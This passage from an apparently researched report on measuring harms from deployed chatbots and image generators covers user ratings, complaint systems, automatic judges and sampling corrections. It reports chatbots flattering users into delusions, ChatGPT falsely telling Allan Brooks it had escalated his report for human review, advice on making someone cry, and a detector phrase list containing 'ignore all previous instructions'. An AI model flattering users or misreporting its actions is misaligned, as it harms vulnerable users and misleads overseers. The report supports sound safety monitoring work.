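Users can also spontaneously report a new kind of harm before the company is looking for it. In March 2025, OpenAI's executives were receiving emails from users about strange, revelatory conversations with ChatGPT, according to MIT Media Lab's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. The Khaleej Times version of the article adds that the company's investigators were then looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or distress.

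### How users rated conversations that could harm them

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had a language model grade more than 500,000 Claude conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The model looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a delusion, declare a user's partner "toxic", or write every message that a user sends to someone they are dating. The researchers then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings among the flagged conversations with the share across all the rated conversations.

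They did the same for conversations in which the user seemed to have been affected already, by adopting a false belief or by acting on Claude's words:

| What Claude could distort | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Above baseline | Above baseline |
| Values | Above baseline | Below baseline |
| Actions | Above baseline | Below baseline |

Users therefore tended to like these conversations at the time. Those who had sent a message Claude wrote for them often regretted it later, saying things like "it wasn't me", and rated the conversation poorly. Those who had come to believe something false still approved of the conversation, presumably because they still believed it.

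The two drops below baseline are weaker evidence than they look. The grading model identified these cases partly from expressions of regret, and people who have just expressed regret will seldom give a thumbs up. The figure for values may also be based on very few conversations, since a separate search of 1.5 million ordinary conversations found no case in which a user's values had demonstrably shifted. The result for beliefs may be biased the other way, because the model identified those cases partly from remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that are likely to give a thumbs up.

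The higher ratings in the first column may have other explanations. A rating covers the whole conversation, so a user may have liked some other part of it. People discussing their private lives may also give higher ratings, whatever the chatbot tells them. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern in every subject area they examined, so differences between subjects are unlikely to explain it.

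Only some of these conversations involve unrequested harm. A user who asks for a ready-made message to an ex-partner gets what they asked for, even if they later regret sending it. But a user who describes being followed and asks "am I crazy?" has not asked Claude to falsely confirm that government agents are after them. If Claude does, the harm is unrequested, and the user may well give the response a thumbs up.

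The ratings are also a poor guide to trends. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose over the year, but Sharma and colleagues could not determine why. One explanation they suggest is that users send less feedback about simple failures as models improve, so other problems make up a larger share of the feedback.

### Why complaints miss harms that please the user

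With ordinary under-reporting, ten times as many harms still produce roughly ten times as many reports. But for harms that users enjoy, complaints can stay flat or even fall as the harm increases.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a chatbot has a million conversations a day and users rate 1% of them. Ratings are 80% thumbs up for ordinary conversations and 90% for conversations that feed a delusion. A new version then raises the share of such conversations from 0.1% to 1%. There are now ten times as many harmful conversations, but thumbs-down ratings fall from 1,999 a day to 1,990, which a manager watching the ratings would see as a slight improvement.

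Comparing versions does not solve the problem of under-reporting, because a more flattering version probably does more harm and makes its users less willing to complain. This kind of under-reporting does not cancel out of the reporting odds ratio.

Patients can also like a drug that harms them, such as an addictive painkiller. A doctor or pharmacist has at least some chance of noticing the harm, whereas conversations with a chatbot are usually private.

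Users' reactions can be misleading about which model is more harmful, as OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o shows. In April 2025 the company released an update that, it said, "aimed to please the user", including by validating doubts and urging impulsive actions. It missed the problem before launch and began withdrawing the update within days. Some of the examples that alarmed people came from users who were testing the model, including one who pretended to have an eating disorder and received encouragement. These users were well placed to complain because the flattery had not worked on them. When OpenAI later tried to retire GPT-4o, so many users objected that it restored the model for paying subscribers. An analyst who only counted complaints would have concluded that the less flattering replacement was more harmful.

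### Using a user's worsening mood to choose what to read

People often react to a bad answer by repeating the question, becoming curt or getting discouraged, without reporting it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses these reactions to find problems that nobody has reported.

Language models acting as judges read past ChatGPT conversations from users whose settings allow it and look for places where the user's mood worsens. They then assess whether ChatGPT's behavior could have caused the change, quote their evidence, and group similar problems. Nobody has to specify the type of failure in advance, which is useful for harms that no complaint form has a category for.

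Sheahan reports that conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A reviewer who reads only those conversations will find about twice as many violations per hour as in other conversations, but could miss most of the total. For example, if the user's mood worsens in 5% of conversations and violations are twice as common there, those conversations contain only about 10% of all violations. Sheahan does not report how common worsening moods or violations are, so the true share is unknown.

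The doubling may also be partly an artefact. A judge that can see a user becoming upset may be more likely to report a violation. Upsetting subjects may lead to more violations, whether or not the violations upset anyone.

A user's reaction sometimes contains information available nowhere else. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or the whole row. ChatGPT wrote a macro that deleted whole rows, with no backup, and the user then reported that all their data was gone. A judge reading only the request and the macro could easily have passed it. The harm was unrequested because the user had not meant to ask for everything else to be deleted.

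Users seemed unable to notice some of the problems the judges found. A worsening mood can lead a judge to examine a conversation even when the user blames something else or does not know what is wrong. In another example, a user wanted to make a girl they liked cry, and ChatGPT suggested tactics. The judge examined the conversation because the user was growing anxious about getting a reply from her, but it objected mainly to the advice. The user had requested this harm, and its likely victim was the girl, who was not part of the conversation and could not have rated it.

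This method is still likely to miss people who are delighted by what a chatbot tells them, at least until they stop believing it. To find those conversations, a deployer has to grade a sample of its traffic regardless of how users felt.

### The complaint of Allan Brooks

Users who do try to complain may not know how. In another of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT repeatedly promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. It made a similar false promise to a user trying to report a serious harm.

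In May 2025, ChatGPT spent nearly a month persuading Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical flaws in the internet and that the fate of the world was in his hands. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed more than a million words of transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) reports that when Brooks realised what had happened, he wrote in the chat that OpenAI needed to know immediately. ChatGPT answered that it would "escalate this conversation internally". A few hours later, it said it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation was awaiting human review as a "high-severity incident".

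None of this was true. ChatGPT could not send a conversation to a human reviewer or see whether an automatic system had flagged one, and OpenAI confirmed this to Adler by email. A less sceptical user might have believed that the company had their report and stopped there.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team about the "severe psychological impact" of the experience and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he received instructions for changing the name ChatGPT called him. He protested that he was reporting psychological harm, and received a general explanation of why chatbots make things up and a suggestion to press thumbs down on incorrect answers. He had described the harm clearly and offered evidence, but after a third attempt he still saw no sign that his report had reached anyone who could act on it.

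OpenAI already had tools that might have found the problem without him. In March 2025 it published a set of automatic classifiers, developed with the MIT Media Lab, that look for signs of unhealthy emotional reliance in chats. Adler ran some of them on Brooks's conversations. In a sample of 200 messages, they labelled more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*. Futurism reported that they labelled more than 90% as affirming that he was unique, and that OpenAI had not said whether it used the classifiers on live traffic.

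These results show that the classifiers respond to a conversation like this one, but not that they could have picked it out from millions of others. Chatbots often agree with people, so the classifiers might also flag most ordinary conversations, which would make them useless as an alarm. To rule this out, OpenAI would have to run the same classifiers on a random sample of ordinary conversations. A support worker could have recognised Brooks's complaint from the first email without such a test, given a category for psychological harm and someone to forward the complaint to.

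### How many conversations people can read

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* explains that when the company's systems detect a user planning to harm others, "a small team" reviews the conversation and can ban the account. Connecticut Public (2026) describes a newer feature that lets users name a trusted contact. If ChatGPT detects a risk of suicide or self-harm, it encourages the user to talk to that person and alerts a team at OpenAI. ChatGPT notifies the contact only if the team also sees a risk.

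Such teams cannot read everything. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing material in millions of messages. According to Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI's figures imply that more than 1.35 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in their chats. If reading one conversation for each of them took five minutes, OpenAI would need about 2,800 full-time reviewers for this risk alone. Long conversations are the hardest to review, and delusions tend to build up in them. At 250 words a minute, reading a million words of Brooks's transcripts would take 67 hours.

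The number of people a company assigns to read complaints depends partly on its priorities. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, indicates how many. A company that can pay for this can probably pay for more people to read complaints. But some of the prompts contained sensitive personal information, and every extra reader adds to the intrusion. Constantin also notes that a 2025 ruling by Europe's top court requires the company that collects such data to tell users about it. Someone who reports a conversation at least expects a person to look at it, which is a good reason to give complaints priority over other conversations.

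Deployers can use a judge to rank complaints by apparent seriousness, but reviewers should also read a random sample of the lower-ranked ones. Suppose a team can read 500 of the 20,000 complaints it receives each week. If it reads the 400 that rank highest and a random 100 of the rest, it can check for serious complaints that the judge ranked too low. Even if none of the 100 is serious, by the rule of three up to 3% of the rest could be, which would leave nearly 600 serious complaints unread each week.

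### What a report should contain

Most of what a drug safety centre has to ask for, a deployer can attach automatically:

| Item | Supplied by | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The exchange, with the harmful output marked | Product | Lets a reviewer confirm the harm |
| Model version, preset, filters and date | Product | Identifies the exact product |
| Account and output identifiers | Product | Reveals duplicates and repeated testing |
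| Kind of harm, and who suffered it | User | Separates nudity from garbled lettering |
| Whether the user asked for it | User | Separates unrequested harm from misuse |

The product should save a copy of the exchange when the user presses the button, because the original may be deleted later. Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time and rated ones for longer, which is why Sharma and colleagues could study a year of ratings. Some users will not want to share a whole conversation to report one picture, so the form should let them send only the relevant part.

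The question about whether the user asked for the content should offer at least three answers: yes, no, and "I asked for something milder". The last would cover many users of Grok's "spicy" preset. Reviewers should then compare the answer with the exchange, because people can sincerely disagree about what they requested. OPB's *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (2026) reports that ChatGPT told a Californian woman named Small that she was 42,000 years old and had lived many lives. She already believed in past lives but insists she never asked for role play. Only the transcript can show whether an earlier message invited it, and even that may be ambiguous in a long conversation.

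A harm report should also be separate from a rating, so that someone can report one bad reply in a conversation they otherwise liked. If a user tries to complain in the chat, the chatbot should open the reporting form or say that it cannot pass the message on. A receipt with a reference number would let users like Brooks check whether a report was actually filed or the chatbot made it up.

Users often don't regret relying on a reply until later, so they need to be able to report old conversations as well as the latest reply. A week or two after a conversation, a deployer could also ask a random sample of users how the advice turned out. This would identify some users who liked a drafted message until they sent it, but not those who still believe something false the model told them.

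### Estimating the reporting probability

To learn what share of harms its users report, a deployer has to look for harms among outputs that nobody reported. Suppose users report R outputs that reviewers confirm as harmful, and N outputs go unreported. Reviewers grade a random sample of n unreported outputs and find k harmful ones. Then:

**reporting probability ≈ R ÷ (R + N × k/n)**

For example, an image generator might make 100 million pictures in a month and receive 300 confirmed user reports of unrequested nudity. If a random sample of 200,000 unreported pictures contains six more cases, that implies about 3,000 unreported cases in total, so users reported roughly 300 out of 3,300, or 9%. With only six cases in the sample, the 95% interval for that count runs from about 2.2 to 13.1, so the reporting probability could be anywhere from 4% to 21%. The deployer is still in a far better position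 than a drug regulator, because it can narrow the range by grading more pictures.

Grading 200,000 pictures requires a judge. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless picture in 10,000, it will add about 20 false cases to the six real ones, but a person can check 26 pictures in a few minutes. Harmful pictures that the judge misses are harder to correct for. If it misses half of them, the number of unreported cases doubles and the reporting probability falls to about 5%.

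For each kind of harm, the deployer should separately estimate the share of harmful outputs that users report, since they may report 9% of nude pictures and almost none of the replies that confirm a delusion. Where that share is close to zero, complaints are no use for monitoring and the deployer has to rely on graded samples. The deployer should also compare the share between versions where it has enough data. If users report 9% of the old version's nude pictures and 18% of the new version's, the new version would receive twice as many complaints per picture made even if both versions produced nudity equally often.

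## Production traffic graded by automatic judges

A deployer can estimate how often its model produces harmful outputs by grading a random sample of its logged outputs and dividing the number of harmful ones by the sample size. This doesn't depend on complaints, so it also counts harms that nobody complained about. Drug regulators cannot calculate such a rate from spontaneous reports, because many harms go unreported and the reports don't show how many people took the drug.

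People cannot read enough outputs to measure a harm that occurs once in ten thousand, so the deployer needs automatic judges to do most of the grading. When a harm is rare, the judges' mistakes can easily outnumber the actual harms.

### The procedure

For unrequested harm, the deployer has to grade both the request and the output:

1. Draw a random sample of outputs from the logs, each with its settings and everything the user had sent up to that point.
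2. Have one judge label each request as harmful or harmless, without access to the output.
3. Have a second judge label each output.
4. Keep the harmful outputs that followed harmless requests.
5. Have people label a subsample by hand, including some outputs that the judge passed as harmless.
6. Use the hand labels to estimate the judges' error rates and correct the count.

The request judge does not receive the output, which could bias its reading of the request. "A woman on a beach in summer" is a harmless request, but a judge that also receives the resulting nude picture may interpret the request as hinting at nudity. Human labellers should not see the judge's verdicts for the same reason. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), an audit of a judge that checks recommended films and products against a catalogue, acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict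 and biased labellers towards agreeing with it.

The deployer also has to choose whether the judge grades single outputs or whole conversations. A nude picture is harmful by itself, so it makes sense to grade pictures one at a time. A delusion can build up over a hundred replies that each look fairly innocent, so the judge has to read the whole conversation.

### Errors in judging the request

Suppose a million outputs include 1,000 harmful ones, of which users requested 900, and the output judge makes no mistakes. If the request judge labels 5% of the 900 harmful requests as harmless, the deployer wrongly counts 45 cases of misuse as unrequested harm. If the request judge also labels 10% of the other 100 requests as harmful, the deployer misses 10 real cases. The deployer then counts 135 cases of unrequested harm instead of 100.

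The count also rises with misuse. If successful misuse doubles to 1,800 cases and nothing else changes, the count includes 90 of those cases instead of 45 and rises from 135 to 180. The deployer would see a 33% increase in unrequested harm even though the actual amount had not changed.

The relevant error rates are those for requests that led to harmful outputs, and these requests are probably harder to judge than most. A judge will hardly ever mistake a request for a lasagne recipe for a harmful one, but pornographic outputs are more likely to come from ambiguous requests, such as those for swimwear pictures or those made with Grok's "spicy" preset. A judge could therefore be right about 99.9% of all requests and still be wrong about one in five of those that led to harmful outputs. A third label for ambiguous requests would help, because the deployer could then report the rate with and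 without them.

An ordinary content filter is poor at judging whether a user requested harmful output. In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) ran two detectors on 1.5 million user messages from 2023, most of them from a site where people test and compare models. One was OpenAI's moderation classifier, which detects toxic content. The other was a list of phrases that people use to abuse or pressure a model, such as "ignore all previous instructions". The classifier flagged only 38.6% of the messages that matched the list. Many of the rest were false matches, but some were jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its rules and need not contain toxic words. A deployer that used such a filter to judge requests would label many jailbreaks as harmless and count the pornography they produced as unrequested.

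Misuse also differs greatly between models. In the same data, the share of conversations in which the classifier found harassment by the user ranged from 0.54% to 7.21% across 24 models. The differences between models were larger for first messages, which users send before the model has replied, than for later ones, so Zeng and colleagues conclude that they arose mostly because the models attracted different people. If a model is popular with people who want pornography, there is more misuse for the request judge to mislabel as harmless, and the model's rate of unrequested harm can look worse than a rival's even if both treat harmless requests equally well. Someone can correct these errors by reading all 135 requests behind the count, which would take an afternoon.

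### What the published rates count

Published studies of real traffic count at least three different things: distress in the user, the potential for harm, and harmful output.

Sharma and colleagues, whose work on user ratings came up earlier, mainly studied potential. They took a random sample of 1,499,397 Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small, cheap model removed those with little bearing on the subject, such as coding help, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then graded the remaining 110,233 for how far they could distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. Anthropic's summary gives the results as shares of all conversations:

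| What Claude could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Values | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

At 100 million conversations a day, the severe rate for beliefs would mean about 76,000 severe cases. The beliefs grade is fairly close to a measure of harmful output, since "severe" means that Claude confirmed a delusion or made something up. The actions grade depends more on the user, because "severe" means that someone has handed over many of their decisions. Signs that a distortion had happened were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for beliefs and 0.018% for actions. Those figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

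The severe rates depend on how well the judge separates severe cases from moderate ones. Sharma and colleagues compared its grades with 350 human labels, one for each of seven scales in 50 conversations. The judge matched the label exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. Errors of one level still matter because moderate cases are much more common than severe ones. For beliefs, a million conversations contained about 4,100 moderate and 770 severe cases by the judge's count. If the judge had graded even 400 moderate cases as severe, more than half of the 770 would be false. The 50 conversations are not enough to determine whether this happened, because the researchers deliberately included many severe ones.

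Errors by the first, cheaper model probably matter less. In a test on 5,000 conversations, it discarded about 12% of those the larger model rated moderate or severe. If it discarded severe cases at the same rate, the figure for beliefs would rise from 1 in 1,300 to about 1 in 1,150. Sharma and colleagues advise against treating their rates as precise.

OpenAI's best-known figures count distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates:

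| Possible sign in what the user wrote | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance on ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

Counting users rather than messages changes the rate by a factor of three to seven. In the first row, the definition also changes, because the share of users covers only explicit signs while the share of messages includes implicit ones as well. None of these figures measures how ChatGPT replied, and some of these users may have received good answers.

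OpenAI published only relative changes in the rate of bad replies in real traffic. After an update to GPT-5, ChatGPT gave an estimated 65% to 80% fewer replies that fell short of the company's rules. Outsiders cannot calculate the current rate from this, because the rate before the update could have been 10% or 0.1%. OpenAI did publish absolute failure rates for test conversations, such as 9% for suicide and self-harm, but it chose those conversations for their difficulty and warned that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Mengesha and colleagues had to apply such test results to every at-risk conversation because they had no better data.

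*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) does count harmful output. When users disclosed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, the chatbot encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9% of cases. The logs record delusional spirals, in which the chatbot was probably already behaving unusually badly, so multiplying this percentage by OpenAI's figures would not give a reliable rate for all of ChatGPT.

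### Rates for image generators

Nobody appears to have published how often an image generator in production use creates harmful images that users didn't request. The closest figures are for Grok, which posts many of its images publicly on X, so outsiders could sample them.

The New York Times (2026) analysed 525,000 images that Grok posted between 1 and 7 January 2026. One AI model screened them for women and another for sexual content, and people checked a selection of the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 from roughly 4.6 million images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images (65%) were sexualised, which implies about 3 million in total. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which implies more than 23,000 in total.

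Grading errors could affect the estimate of sexualised images of children much more than the estimate that 65% of images were sexualised. If a judge mistook adults for children in 0.8% of the sexualised images, it would produce about 101 false cases, enough to account for the whole finding. The same number of errors about whether an image was sexualised would change the 65% by half a percentage point. Checking the 101 images by hand is therefore much more important than checking the other 12,894.

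AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers more than 20,000 images and 50,000 user requests. It reports that 53% of the images showed people in minimal clothing and 2% showed people whom Google's Gemini judged to appear 18 or younger. The 2% includes non-sexual images, so it is not comparable with the campaign group's 101 in 20,000.

Like the rate of disallowed sexual content in ChatGPT traffic, all these figures combine requested and unrequested harm. Users presumably asked for most of the sexualised images. AI Forensics collected both requests and images, so researchers could apply the two-judge procedure if they can match each image to its request.

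OpenAI's 2023 *DALL·E 3 System Card*, which covers an earlier image generator, used a definition much closer to unrequested harm. OpenAI measured how often harmless but "potentially leading" prompts produced racy pictures. These were test prompts, so the result does not give a rate for real use.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Suppose a generator makes a million outputs, of which 100 are harmful. The judge has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90 of the 100. Its specificity is 99.9%, so it also flags one harmless output in a thousand:

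| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 1,000 | 1,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 998,900 | 998,910 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Very few judges are this accurate, yet only 8% of the alarms are correct. A deployer that reported the flagged share as its harm rate would overstate that rate by a factor of 11. OpenAI gives the same warning about its own figures and compares its task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

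When a harm is common, a judge's false positives and false negatives can partly cancel. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which moved the overall rate by only 4 percentage points. Such errors cannot cancel in the example above, because the judge has 999,900 chances to raise a false alarm and only 100 to miss a harm.

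Sharma and colleagues' figure for signs of distorted actions, 0.018% of conversations, has a similar weakness. They looked for these signs only in conversations with moderate or severe potential for action distortion, about 9,000 in every million, and found them in 180. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of the 9,000 would produce the same count even if no user's actions had been distorted. The researchers had only a handful of real examples for refining this judge. They argue that a judge prone to false positives would have produced many spurious cases when they searched the larger dataset. This is plausible, but it doesn't measure the judge's false positive rate.

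### The Rogan-Gladen correction

If a deployer knows its judge's error rates, it can work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. The flagged outputs are the harmful ones that the judge catches plus the harmless ones that it wrongly flags:

**flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

Solving this for the true rate gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

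**true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this correction to language-model judges and estimates both error rates from a hand-labelled set. In the example, the flagged share is 0.109%. Subtracting the 0.1% expected from false alarms leaves 0.009%, and dividing by 0.899 gives the true rate of 0.01%, or 100 harmful outputs in a million.

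The difficulty is that a deployer never knows the specificity exactly, and small errors in it have large effects:

| Assumed specificity | Estimated harmful outputs per million |
|---|---|
| 99.91% | 211 |
| 99.90% | 100 |
| 99.89% | −11 |

An error of a hundredth of a percentage point in the specificity is enough to double the estimate or make it negative. People would have to label about 380,000 harmless outputs by hand to measure the specificity that precisely with 95% confidence. An error in the sensitivity changes the estimate much less. If the deployer assumed a sensitivity of 80% instead of 90%, it would estimate 113 harmful outputs instead of 100.

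Negative estimates occur in practice. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue was estimated from only three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to find similar comments in pairs of peer reviews, replaces negative results with zero. Its judge had a specificity of 96.8%, so this happens whenever the judge flags fewer than 3.2% of the pairs. A deployer should be wary of replacing negative estimates with zero, since a reader may take the zero to mean that there was no harm. It is more honest to report the interval and say that the harm is too rare for this judge to measure.

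The correction also fails if the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored an AI agent handling transactions in live use. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although people confirmed 23 defects.

Corrections of this kind work better for common problems. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) reports that a language model labelled 12.8% of 2,977 British police incident logs as containing evidence of substance misuse. After human review, a related correction reduced this estimate to 5.0%, with a 95% interval from 3.7% to 6.5%, which is precise enough to use.

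The error rates also have to hold for the traffic the deployer is grading. A specificity measured in March may be wrong in April if the deployer has since launched a feature that produces many borderline pictures. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that epidemiologists have long warned against applying the formula indiscriminately. It also finds that researchers who use language-model judges routinely report raw scores without any correction, which is usually worse when the harm is rare.

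### Checking the alarms by hand

A deployer can avoid estimating the specificity by having people read the alarms. The example has only 1,090 alarms, and a few days' reading would show that 90 are real. If there are too many to read, people can check a random sample and multiply the fraction that are real by the total number of alarms.

Zeng and colleagues corrected their estimate of how often users mistreat models in this way. At least one of their detectors, the phrase list or the classifier's harassment and hate categories, flagged 3.00% of messages. They checked a sample from each group:

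| Flagged by | Messages | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase list only | 28,515 | 39.5% |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% |
| Moderation classifier only | 13,244 | 8.1% |

Multiplying each row and adding the results gives about 13,500 confirmed messages, or 0.90% of the total. Another language model did most of the checking, and one researcher relabelled only 107 items, so the corrected figure also depends on an automatic judge.

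This method removes false alarms but does not find missed cases. Zeng and colleagues also examined 29 messages that neither detector had flagged, and found mistreatment in 4 of them. If that share held for all unflagged messages, the detectors would have missed nearly 200,000 cases, about 15 times as many as they found. A sample of 29 is too small to support that estimate, and the researchers used a broader definition of mistreatment for these messages. Still, the 4 misses are a good reason to check more of the messages that the judge passes.

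### Sampling more heavily where harm is likely

Random sampling is a slow way to find misses. In the example, the judge missed 10 harmful outputs among 998,910, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of the 998,910 at random would probably find none. Sampling the outputs that are likely to be harmful at a higher rate, then adjusting the results for the uneven sampling, is more efficient.

Most judges can give a score as well as a verdict, and the deployer can use it to divide the outputs into groups. Each hand-checked output then stands for as many outputs as its group contains per output checked, which is its weight:

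| Judge's score | Outputs | Checked by hand | Weight | Harmful outputs found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1 | 90 | 90 |
| Borderline | 20,000 | 4,000 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Low | 978,910 | 4,000 | 245 | 0 | 0 |

The deployer reads 9,090 outputs and estimates that its traffic contains 100 harmful ones. If it had picked the same number to read at random, it would have had a 40% chance of finding no harmful ones.

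Nearly all the remaining uncertainty is in the bottom row. The reviewers found no harmful outputs among the 4,000 they checked, but by the rule of three, that group could still contain up to about 730. If they had found one, the estimate would have jumped from 100 to 345. The estimate is still unbiased, since such jumps balance out on average, but one month's figure can be badly off.

The best way to reduce this uncertainty is to use information other than the judge's score, such as user complaints or the subject of the conversation, to move likely harms out of the bottom group. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which accounts for about 40% of all use. A deployer concerned about delusions should therefore sample personal conversations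 heavily and programming lightly. It should still sample some programming conversations, because weighting cannot correct for a group with no samples.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) generalizes this idea. Each output counts as the estimated probability that it is harmful, given the judge's label. In the example, a flagged output would count as 0.08 and an unflagged one as 0.00001. The analyst then adds the average difference between the human labels and these values. In simulations that *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* cites, methods of this kind had the greatest advantage over the Rogan-Gladen formula when the judge was poor.

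The interval around any of these estimates should account for repeated messages. Of the messages that Zeng and colleagues flagged, 37.4% were exact copies of an earlier one. If one user sends the same prompt 50 times and gets 50 nude pictures, the deployer learns less than it would from 50 different users. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by recalculating its estimate 10,000 times, each time randomly selecting whole papers instead of single pairs and slightly varying the judge's error rates. A deployer could do the same but select users instead of papers.

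### Clio and the conversations that staff cannot read

Hand checks conflict with privacy, because people tell chatbots things that they would not want an employee to read. Anthropic's answer is a system called Clio, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, in *Clio*, describe in detail. It works in stages:

1. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. A program groups conversations with similar summaries.
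3. Another model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system discards groups that come from too few accounts or conversations.
5. A model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

Analysts see only the surviving descriptions, which Clio arranges from broad subjects to narrow ones. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups. When they gave Clio 19,476 invented conversations on known subjects, it assigned 94% to the right category. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

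Clio can show deployers where their automatic judges make mistakes. Tamkin and colleagues compared how often Anthropic's safety classifiers flagged each group of conversations with another model's rating of how concerning the group was. The classifiers wrongly flagged people who wanted help with a CV and Dungeons & Dragons players who entered their characters' combat statistics. They often missed translations of sexually explicit text. A deployer could use such comparisons to decide which groups to sample more heavily.

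Clio is poorly suited to finding rare harms by itself, as Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge. Step 4 removes a harm if it has affected only three people. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore runs Clio without steps 4 and 5 and can link the results to individual accounts. A small number of authorised staff can then read conversations that the system has flagged for breaking its rules. They can recognise false alarms this way, but they cannot count misses because they may read only flagged conversations.

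Sharma and colleagues faced the same limit. No researcher read the 1.5 million conversations, so the human labels for testing the judge came from conversations that users had sent to Anthropic by rating them. Nobody knows whether the judge is equally accurate on conversations that users did not rate. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated and human-validated monitoring as an open question. One possible compromise is to ask a random sample of users for permission to read a conversation, although those who agree may differ from those who refuse.

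Privacy rules also keep some traffic out of the sample. Anthropic's published Clio results cover only individual users of its free and Pro plans. They leave out business customers on its Team and Enterprise plans, and everyone who reaches Claude through the API, which other companies use to build their own products. Even safety investigations exclude organisations that have an agreement that Anthropic will not retain their data. Sharma and colleagues could examine only single conversations, so they could not see whether someone returned the next day with the same delusion. Their main sample covers only one week.

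The effect of these gaps depends on how different the missing traffic is. If 30% of a deployer's traffic is excluded from sampling and has three times the harm rate of the rest, the true overall rate is 1.6 times the measured one. The difference could be much larger for a particular harm. For example, if a toy company builds a children's drawing app on another company's image model, and its contract forbids the model's owner to keep any data, the owner's sample will never include nude pictures from that app. Only the toy company can log and grade them.

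## Replays and controlled tests with harmless requests

Grading a sample of traffic shows how often a model produces harmful outputs, but not why. Suppose a user asks for a picture of a nurse at work, gets pornography and complains, and the deployer confirms the complaint in its logs. The deployer still needs to know how often this request goes wrong and whether last week's update caused the failure. It can investigate with a replay, which means running a logged request or conversation through a model again. Doctors do something similar when they stop a drug, and occasionally give it again, to see whether it caused a reaction. But they can rarely repeat the test, and it may harm the patient.

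### How doctors judge a single case

The Naranjo scale, which researchers at the University of Toronto published in 1981, is a questionnaire for judging whether a drug caused a particular patient's reaction. LiverTox, a US government reference work on liver damage from drugs, lists the scale's ten questions and the points for each answer. The last column below contains suggested equivalents for a generative model, which are not part of the scale.

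| Question | Yes | No | Equivalent for a harmful output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there earlier conclusive reports of this reaction? | +1 | 0 | Is this a known failure of the version? |
| Did it begin after the patient took the drug? | +2 | −1 | Does the log show that the model produced it? |
| Did it improve when the patient stopped the drug or had an antidote? | +1 | 0 | Does it stop without the suspected component? |
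| Did it return when the patient took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | Does it recur on replay? |
| Could something else have caused it? | −1 | +2 | Could the request or another component explain it? |
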